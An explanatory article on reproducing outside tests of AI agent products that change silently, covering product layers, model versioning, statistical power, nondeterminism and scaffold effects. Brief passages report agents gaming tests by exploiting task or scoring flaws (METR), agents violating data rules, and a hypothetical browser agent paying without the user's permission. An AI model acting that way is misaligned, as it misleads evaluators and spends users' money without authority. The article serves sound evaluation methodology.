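# Reproducibility of outside tests of AI agent products that change without notice

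## What an outside test of an agent product measures

An AI agent product is a service in which an AI model carries out multi-step tasks by using tools to edit files, run programs, click through websites or fill in forms. Well-known kinds include coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. Many business software companies also sell agents that update customer records or answer support requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information about third-party testing for 23 of them.

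In an outside test, someone other than the vendor gives the product a set of tasks and checks each outcome. Each complete attempt at a task is called a run. The tester might check a coding task by running automated tests on the changed code, and a refund request by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. The tester then publishes the share of successes, say 62%, next to the product's name, and readers take it as a fact about that product.

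A vendor can replace almost everything in an agent product without changing its name. A replacement made without an announcement is a silent change. Whether anyone can reproduce a score of 62% depends on what the vendor was running under that name on the day of the test.

### The layers of an agent product

In an everyday job for a coding agent, the owner of a small web shop writes that the invoice page shows the wrong date to customers in Australia and asks for a fix. Two files cause the fault, one that stores the date and one that prints it, and the project has automated tests. In a good run, the agent finds and changes both files, then runs the tests before it reports back.

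The central component is the model, the trained neural network that reads the request and produces text, including the commands that open files or start programs. One model version may trace the fault to both files, while another patches only the visible page. Vendors routinely change the model without changing the product's name. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the guide to model settings in Claude Code, shows that the default for Max plan subscribers moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and then to Opus 5.5 across successive versions of the program.

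The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop around the model that lets a text generator finish a job. Many developers and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) call it the harness. Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds shorten the earlier part of the session as they go, which developers call compaction. If a new version of the scaffold drops the note about the second file during compaction, the same model fixes only half the bug. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction.

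An outside test also measures the product's settings. The most important one for agents is usually reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before and between actions. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort level when Claude fails by skipping a file or not running the tests. Either mistake would spoil the invoice job, so a lower default could spoil it too. Claude Code starts Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, though Anthropic found in its own tests that the newer model at medium matched or beat the older one at high on coding and knowledge work. Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, so "medium" is hard to interpret without the model's name.

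Safety filters can change which model does the work. Claude Code runs Opus 5.5 with classifiers, small programs that look for risky content. When they flag a request as cybersecurity, Claude Code re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model for the rest of the session. This can happen on the first request, because that request includes background about the project as well as the user's words. For example, if the shop's code includes a file of security checks for the login page, that file could trigger the switch. The session also keeps its effort level, so it continues on Opus 4.8 at medium, whereas a new session on that model would start at high. A notice appears in the transcript, but a tester who saves only passes and failures would not see it.

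Routing is how the provider chooses which model or server answers each request. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a mode of its coding assistant that picks a model based on the request's complexity and which models are available at the time. The invoice request might go to one model on a busy afternoon and to another the next morning. GitHub adds that the models the mode chooses from will change over time, but that users can see which one answered by hovering over the response.

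Last, the result depends on the files, websites and outside services the agent acts on. The invoice project might download a date library each time it runs. If the library's volunteer maintainers release a faulty version overnight, the tests fail whatever the agent did. Browser agents are more exposed because they work on other people's sites. Control over the product itself can also be split, so a change can come from a company that isn't named on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that for HubSpot's Breeze agents, HubSpot runs the orchestration, OpenAI supplies the models and the business customer fills in the instructions.

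A configuration is the combination of model version, scaffold version, settings, safeguards, region, account type and date. A test score describes one configuration, and it applies to the product only while the product has that configuration. Vendors often change configurations to fix faults, or to reduce the cost and waiting time of each request by using a smaller model or less reasoning. They may also need new filters, prompts or routing rules when a new kind of misuse or harm is discovered.

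### Testing through an API and testing the product

A tester can reach a vendor's model through the API or by signing in to the product as a customer. The API is the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model. Testers who use it usually supply their own scaffold, choose the settings and log every request. Testers who sign in as customers use the model with the vendor's scaffold, prompts and filters in place.

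The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four consumer chatbots, distinguishes between the model (including any safety training in its weights), the developer system behind the API, and the consumer application. It treats the API as the vendor's thinnest deployment, but notes that it can still include filters on requests and responses. An API test therefore measures the model together with a small system around it.

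Outside testers can find it hard to tell how an application differs from its API. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the user did not write. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company updates these instructions from time to time, and the updates do not apply to the API. For current models, it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. An outsider trying to reproduce the app through the API would therefore have to guess some of the instructions.

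Results from testing a model do not automatically apply to a product built on it, or vice versa. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), written by three Microsoft employees, argues that a product can inherit a model's weakness without failing at the rate testers measured in the model. Access controls in the product may stop a bad action before it does harm. But a product that can read company documents and send email can also leak secrets in ways that a test of the bare model did not cover. An API test is good evidence about what a model can do in a known set-up, but finding out what customers get requires testing the product they use.

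### Snapshots and aliases

Vendors offer models as snapshots and through aliases. A snapshot is a dated version that the vendor says will not change. An alias is a name that the vendor may point at different versions over time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives both for one older model, with `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as the snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent dated version. A tester has pinned the version if they request the snapshot, and receive it, throughout a test and any repeat of it.

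A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names with its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot although it looks like an older alias. Conversely, OpenAI's *Changelog* calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, but the company moved that name to a newer model four times between late June and late November 2026. An alias can also select different models for different users on the same day. In Claude Code, `opus` selects Opus 5.5 for users who connect through Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 for those who connect through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that resells access.

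A snapshot also fixes only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced) constant, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's candidates, can all change under the same ID. The company says such an update is the most likely cause when a model starts to behave differently under a stable ID. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI repaired a fault in image handling for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after their release, kept both names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Even an exact model name doesn't identify the scaffold an agent product uses.

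Companies also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for models and tools, including November 30, 2026 for Agent Builder, the company's tool for assembling agents. After a shutdown, an outsider cannot repeat the old test exactly, no matter how good the notes are.

### Why a repeated test can give a different score

Suppose a product solves 62% of a set of tasks in March and 55% of the same tasks in June. The drop could come from chance, a change to the product, a different variant served to this tester, or a change to the environment or grader. More than one of these may have contributed.

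An agent's score can vary by chance even when the product and the test stay the same. Language models generate text partly at random, and over a long task a small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, leads to larger ones. Run-to-run variation is the spread of scores when the same configuration repeats the same test. Testers can reduce the randomness in some models by lowering a setting called temperature, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom value for it. With 100 tasks and a single run at each, a seven-point gap between two scores can easily be due to chance.

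The product may really have become worse or better. Drift is the usual word for a change in a product's true performance over time, whatever the cause. It can happen without a new model name. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, without renaming it. Changes of style also count. OpenAI later adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give more direct answers with less extra detail, and a grader that looks for one of the missing details would record a failure.

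The tester's account may also be the only thing that changed between March and June. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the chat part of ChatGPT in October 2026, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol, while users of the Free and Go plans got the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Later that month the company gradually released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with access depending on plan, region and workspace settings. Two people could have tested "ChatGPT" on the same afternoon and measured different systems. The model can also change from one message to the next. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described a trial in which sensitive or emotional messages could temporarily switch a conversation to another model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

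Results can also change because the test itself changed. A website may move its checkout button, a service that the task depends on may go down for an hour, or the tester may correct a faulty answer key. The rules for counting a success also affect the result. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours when it counted every apparent success. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without them the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours. Separately, when METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it ran models again under the new set-up so that changes in the test would not be mistaken for changes in the models.

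### Two ways to repeat a test

Repeating a test can mean two things. A tester can rerun the same tasks on the same configuration to check whether the original score was a fluke and whether someone else can follow the method and get about the same number. Or the tester can run the tasks on whatever the vendor is serving today to find out how the product performs now, which is what a customer deciding whether to buy it wants to know.

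If an agent product scored 62% in March and scores 55% today, the new result does not show that the March score was wrong, because the product may have changed. A second score of 62% would not show that the product had stayed the same, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

Outside testers can repeat a test more exactly with some products than with others. Claude Code has a version number and accepts full model names, so a tester can record both and request them again, but cannot control the filters and routers on Anthropic's servers. ChatGPT Agent, as Staufer and colleagues describe it, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so an outside tester cannot keep a copy of the scaffold.

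The difference matters most when a tester and a vendor disagree. Suppose a tester reports that a browser agent paid for goods without asking the user in 4 of 20 runs, and the vendor replies that the product has since changed. The reply may be true. Five new runs without the fault would tell the tester little, since an agent that fails one time in five would produce that result by luck about a third of the time. Neither side's statement can be checked if the tester noted only the product's name and the month and the vendor kept no dated public record of its changes (a change log), because nobody can tell which version failed and outsiders can't tell which change was supposed to fix it.

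A favourable score from before an update describes the earlier configuration, just as an unfavourable one does. Palia and colleagues propose a written record that ties each piece of evidence to one versioned configuration and one limited claim. Under their proposal, if the tested system differs from the current one in ways that matter, the person making the claim must argue why the result should carry over, retest the changed parts, or limit the claim to the tested version. Otherwise the claim counts as unsupported. They say that nobody has yet studied whether such records improve decisions. They also point out that one verified serious failure can justify a repair even when its frequency is unknown. After an update, a tester with good notes could therefore still show that the earlier version made those payments and ask the vendor what stopped them.

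## How many repeated runs a comparison needs

A tester who suspects that an update made an agent product worse must first show that its score fell by more than chance would explain. The number of runs this takes depends mainly on how much the score varies when the product hasn't changed and on the smallest fall the tester wants to detect.

### Two kinds of chance error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two reasons why a score can miss the true value. The tester happened to choose these tasks and not others like them, and the agent happened to succeed or fail on this particular attempt at each one. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. If p is the agent's chance of completing a given task, and the tester tries each of N tasks once, then

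variance of the score = (T + R) / N

T is the variance of p from task to task, so it is large when some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. R is the average of p × (1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt. Tasks that the agent always or never completes add nothing to R, and tasks it completes half the time add the most. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. The measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time.

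Take a product that completes 62% of 500 tasks, tried once each. For pass-or-fail tasks, the variance between tasks (T) plus the variance between attempts at the same task (R) equals 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236, which gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Suppose R is 0.1125. If the tester averages K attempts at every task, R shrinks to R/K but T stays the same. Without more tasks, the standard error cannot fall below about 1.6 points, however many attempts the tester makes.

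Whether T matters depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about one fixed set of questions needs to measure only the noise from repeated answers. This applies to a tester who asks whether a product now behaves differently on these 500 tasks. But a claim that the product has become worse at fixing customers' bugs covers tasks outside the set, so the tester has to count both errors.

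For the wider claim, it helps to test both versions on the same tasks and compare them task by task, because a bug that was hard in March is usually still hard in May. Wang gives the example of models that get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding questions. If the tester compares only the totals from single attempts, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. If the tester compares question by question and averages over many attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough. It also helps to spread a fixed number of attempts over many tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate that if T is five times R, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10.

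Miller warns against two shortcuts. The first is counting five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent tests. In the 62% example, this would give a standard error of 2.2 points for the wider claim instead of the correct 3.8. The second is lowering the model's temperature so that its answers vary less. This changes the behaviour being tested, and it can turn random variation within tasks into fixed differences between them, which repeating the same tasks can't average out.

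### Success once, at least once, and every time

The usual headline score is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work that a user can check and retry, such as code with automated tests. pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent should handle the same request correctly every time.

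To estimate them, the tester makes n attempts at each task and counts c successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a,

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) counts all the groups of k attempts that the tester could pick from the n. C(n − c, k) counts the groups made up only of failures, and C(c, k) those made up only of successes. Here are three tasks with five attempts each and k = 2:

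| Task | Successes out of 5 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 | 0/10 = 0.0 |
| Average | | 60% | 77% | 43% |

Five attempts make ten possible pairs. Task B's two failures form one pair, so the other nine pairs contain at least one success. Its three successes form three pairs in which both attempts succeed.

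Putting the observed success rate straight into the probability formula, instead of counting, biases the estimates. For task B, this shortcut gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, instead of 0.9. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k, and gives task B a pass^2 of 0.36 instead of 0.3. The error shrinks with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. For a task with 12 successes in 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass^2 of 0.36 and the count gives 0.35.

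The headline score alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. In the table, 60% squared is 36%, but pass^2 is 43% because the agent never fails task A. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. An update can therefore make a product less dependable without changing the headline score. If tasks A, B and C all moved to a 60% chance of success, the headline score would stay at 60% but pass^2 would drop to 36%.

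Mustahsan and colleagues propose another measure of consistency between attempts, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, or T / (T + R). A value near 1 means that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. They describe two agents that both score 73%, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30, which makes the second much less predictable on any given task. They call values of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor. The 62% product above, with T at about 0.123, has a correlation of 0.52.

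The intraclass correlation depends on the tasks as well as the agent. If an agent has a 95% chance on every task in a set, its correlation is zero because the tasks do not differ, yet its pass^2 is 90%. Using few attempts also inflates the correlation. For GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.43 from two attempts per question and 0.30 from 64. A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the correlation falls, though they argue that the correlation must rise too. On their sample of 50 retrieval questions, with web search, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 64%. The correlation, which is a separate measure of consistency, was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. With 64 attempts at each question, run-to-run luck can't explain a 13-point gain on those questions.

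### The number of runs for a given difference

Suppose the tester keeps the tasks fixed and runs each version through the whole benchmark m times. SD is the standard deviation of the score across runs of one version, and d is the smallest true difference the tester wants to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) derives the required m as follows.

The average of m runs has a standard error of SD / √m, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of SD × √(2/m). At the 5% level, the tester reports a change only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, so two identical versions trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. But the observed difference scatters around the true one. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the tester would notice it only half the time. To notice it 80% of the time,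 which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × SD × √(2/m) and solving for m gives

m = 2 × (2.8 × SD / d)²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median SD of 1.5 points for coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With that SD, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each version, since 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, or 36 runs of each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, use a formula that is easier to remember, 16 × SD² / d², where d is the difference. It gives nearly the same result because 2 × 2.8² is 15.7.

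Suppose a tester ran the benchmark once in March and once in May, and the score fell by 3 points. With an SD of 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the product had not changed, the two scores would differ by no more than about 4.2 points 95% of the time, and by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. The fall may still be real, but a tester with one run of each version would detect a true 3-point fall only about 29% of the time. Four runs of each would raise that to 80%.

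A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence for a vendor's claim that nothing changed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that look for security holes, makes the same point about tests with few repeats. The tester can also report the range of changes consistent with the data, which is more informative. If two versions get identical averages, the 95% range is about 1.4 points either way with nine runs each and 4.2 points with one run each.

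The SD depends on the test. For fixed tasks it is √(R/N), so 100 tasks of the same kind would have an SD of about 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for 500. The earlier fall from 62% to 55% on 100 tasks is therefore within the range expected by chance. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 45 runs of the 100-task benchmark or nine of the 500-task one, which is 4,500 attempts per version in either case. Fewer runs are enough when most tasks get the same result every time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had an SD of only 1.8 points on 50 computer-use tasks, because 48 of them got the same score in all five runs.

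Other procedures vary far more from run to run. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods in which an agent improves its own scaffold, and counts each complete improvement process as one run. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported gap was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark, and detecting a gap of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181.

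A tester usually estimates the SD from a pilot with several runs of one version. The formula treats that SD as known and the scores as roughly bell-shaped. Bjarnason and colleagues checked the shape in twelve sets of ten runs, and eleven passed, though ten runs are too few to reveal a moderate departure. When the formula gives a very small number of runs, that number is too low. With two runs of each version and an SD estimated from those same runs, the threshold for significance is 4.3 standard errors, not 1.96.

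### Failures that never appeared

Some claims are about events that should almost never happen, such as a browser agent paying without permission. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can still put an upper limit on the failure rate p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of "at most 1%", a tester needs about 300 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 475 trials in total to support the same claim.

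Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task and checked every delivered program for violations of data rules. The worst combination had five violations. Two had none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If the worst combination and one of those two had the same true rate, a split as uneven as five against none would occur about 6% of the time.

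A repair to the browser agent that paid without asking in 4 of 20 runs is easier to check, because the old failure rate was high. Fourteen clean runs would be enough to reject a rate of 20%, since 0.8^14 is below 5%. They would not show that the agent is safe, because the rate could still be as high as 19%, or roughly one unauthorised purchase in five runs. Three hundred clean attempts at one checkout page are also little evidence about other shops, so a tester who wants to make a claim about shopping in general needs to test a varied sample of shops.

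### What more runs cannot fix

All these formulas assume that every run of a version tests the same thing. If a tester makes all the runs of the old version in March and all the runs of the new one in May, then

observed difference = effect of the version + effect of the period + chance

The effect of the period includes anything else that changed in between, such as a redesigned website or new safety filters on the vendor's servers. More runs shrink only the last term, so the tester gets a very precise measurement of the first two added together but can't separate them, a problem called confounding.

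Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, making 156 runs with each. The larger model's gain was seven standard errors from zero. But they ran the two models on consecutive days, through a hosted service that could have changed overnight. They checked for such a change in two ways. The first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average to four decimal places, and the gain was similar in an earlier, smaller experiment where runs of the two models overlapped in time. They conclude that a change at the service is an unlikely explanation for the gain, though they can't exclude it.

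Smaller differences are less reliable. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compared how often a customer-service agent got stuck when some or all of its documents were in Chinese. One contrast was only 1.11 points, yet its 95% interval excluded zero. The two sets of runs came from periods at least a day apart, and the provider offered no fixed model version. Comparing task by task could not rule out a change at the provider, because such a change would affect every task in a period. The test also had only 17% power to detect a gap that small, and a significant result from such a weak test tends to exaggerate the effect. The researchers say rerunning both sets in one period, in reverse order, would settle the question, but they did not do so.

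A change during a test also mixes results from different versions. If a product's true score is 62% for five runs and 58% for the next four, the average is about 60%, which describes neither version. If the vendor updates a product halfway through 300 clean trials, the tester has only 150 trials of the current version and can claim only that its failure rate is at most 2%. Comparing early runs with late ones can reveal a large shift, and testers can also check the model itself for signs of a switch, but both checks can miss a small change.

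### Interleaving, reference systems and spread

When both versions are still available, the best remedy is to interleave them, running both in the same period and in random order, so that a busy hour or a broken website is equally likely to affect either one. Engineers who measure software speed on rented cloud servers adopted this method because conditions there change constantly. Abedi and Brecht, in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, found that common ways of comparing speeds could report a 38% difference between two identical systems with 95% confidence.

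Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, ran the two programs at the same time on the same virtual machine. Simultaneous runs remove the bias at once, whereas random interleaving does so only over a long enough experiment. On one group of programs, the confidence intervals were on average five times narrower than with interleaving. The advantage almost vanished when the researchers paired measurements from different moments, so it came from the shared conditions. Agent testers should expect a smaller gain, because much of the variation in an agent's score comes from the model's own random choices, which two agents don't share even when they start at the same time. Simultaneous runs protect against a change in conditions, but the tester still needs the 9 or 36 runs.

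Outside testers often cannot interleave runs of the old and new versions, because the vendor has already withdrawn the old one. They can instead test a reference system of known version alongside the product in both periods, such as a model with downloadable weights that runs on their own computer with a frozen scaffold. If the product's score falls by 5 points between March and May and the reference's falls by 4, most of the fall probably comes from changes in the tasks, the websites or the grader. The estimated change in the product itself is the difference, a fall of 1 point. This estimate combines four averages instead of two, so if both systems' scores vary equally from run to run, detecting a 2-point change takes about 18 runs of each system in each period instead of 9.

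The reference has to react to the same disturbances as the product. A coding agent on the tester's machine would show that a shared software library had broken, but not that a shopping site had started to block browser agents. A reference that solves nearly every task might not react to any disturbance. A local reference also can't separate a deliberate update from an overload on the vendor's servers, because it doesn't use those servers. A fixed snapshot served by the same vendor would share more of the product's disturbances, though the vendor can still change the snapshot's filters and routing.

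Even without an update, runs from a single afternoon share that afternoon's traffic and routing. Suppose a product's true score varies from day to day with an SD of 1 point, and runs on the same day vary with an SD of 1.5 points. The average of nine runs on one day then estimates the product's usual performance with a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for one run on each of nine days. *A Case Study on the Stability of Performance Tests for Serverless Applications* (2021) took three measurements at the same time each day for its long-term study of a cloud service. A fixed hour makes the days easier to compare, but a tester who wants to know what customers get should also vary the hour.

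Spreading the runs out also gives the vendor more time to change the product before the test ends. Nine days is a reasonable compromise for a product that changes monthly, but a poor one if it changes every few days. The tester should record the time and reported version of every run, so anyone who later learns when an update happened can split the results at that point.

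## Controlled experiments on runs, scaffolds and settings

Some researchers have run the same agent many times to see how much its score varies by chance. Others have kept the model fixed and changed one thing around it, such as the scaffold, a setting, the machine or the application the agent works in. Comparing the two kinds of result shows which product changes a tester could hope to detect from the score.

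### Repeating the same run

Bjarnason and colleagues measured their median SD of 1.5 points in the largest experiment on identical runs. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check each fix. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, ran on the researchers' own servers, and the third, Devstral-2, ran through its maker's API. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features.

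In each of the twelve set-ups, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Ranges like these are expected by chance, because ten scores with an SD of 1.5 points usually span 4 or 5 points.

Results on individual tasks are much less certain than the average over 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap between the last two figures means that five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks. The share was still 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a much higher pass@1 of 63.5%.

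Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead ran a single task many times. They gave each agent a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked it to improve the program. They scored the result by its AUC on a million flights that no agent had seen. AUC is the chance that the program rates a late flight as riskier than one that left on time. The starting program scored 0.7148. They used 312 of the study's 584 runs to compare three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) on two models with downloadable weights, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model.

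After excluding ten runs that broke the data rules, the six pairings had averages from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median pairing had an SD of 0.0107 across its own runs, so chance variation between runs mattered more than the choice of pairing. A tester who compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time. Even for the two agents that differed most on one model, a reliable comparison would take about 66 runs of each. Retraining a delivered program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so scoring added almost nothing to the variation.

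Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agents' versions and the models' names but could not hold the hosted services constant, so their standard deviation combines the agents' random variation between runs with the effects of any changes to those services. A customer would see the same combined variation, but it could be larger than the variation of an unchanging system.

Scores can vary even more between runs on long office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a browser on 106 tasks in 23 business applications, most with more than 100 steps, and gave partial credit for each part completed. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations.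 Across the whole benchmark, keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

They attribute the swings to the order of events in a long job. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish the rest. They reset the applications to the same starting state before each run, so leftovers from the previous run can't explain the swings, but a change at the companies serving the models could.

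### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results, because the model then always picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word). This setting did not lower the SD for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The SD rose for four of them, though ten runs are too few to show that the increase was real.

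Part of the reason is that servers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps in a sum can change the answer. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argued that the same request can get slightly different numbers mainly because of other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. The graphics chip's programs divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, which can slightly change the results. The paper argued that a popular explanation, that the chip's many parallel parts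 finish in a different order each time, is not the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip with the same data gives results that are identical down to the last bit.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. But occasionally two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, and the rounding decides which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge further. *Batch-Invariant Kernels* (Chugh) reports a Thinking Machines test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 had one token and 8 had another.

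A difference in what an agent writes can lead it to run a different command. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, tried to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then the agent proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run and checking Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

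Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point where repeated runs diverge. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs had typically diverged by the fifth token at the model's usual temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0, which is still early in the task.

Thinking Machines rewrote the main computations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open-source serving program that adopted the fix. The fix slowed the program by an average of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. The program also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so answers can repeat even at higher temperatures.

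An outside tester can't switch this on in a closed product. Even if the vendor did, agents also read clocks, web pages and the output of other programs, and any difference in these can change what the agent does next. A perfectly repeatable run would also have the drawback Miller sees in low temperatures, because repeating a task would reproduce one chance result instead of averaging over many.

### Changing the scaffold

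The same data from Bjarnason and colleagues show how much a scaffold can affect results. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% in the R2E-Gym scaffold. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, solving 23.9% compared with 16.4% in nano-agent. Some of the difference may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per attempt in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, made a smaller change, comparing two configurations of one scaffold that differed in how they managed the text the model sees. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Lewis gave the model eight minutes per attempt and a window of 20,480 tokens, which is small for a coding job. The new configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 (25%) to 72 (43%). Three other models also improved without further tuning. With a wide window, however, the two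 configurations got similar results on the same benchmark.

Swapping one well-known coding agent for another often makes little more difference than rerunning the same one. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, then repeated each combination unchanged. The second run of a scaffold never matched the first on every task, and changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as repeating the run did. Where the data were good enough to limit the possible difference between two scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

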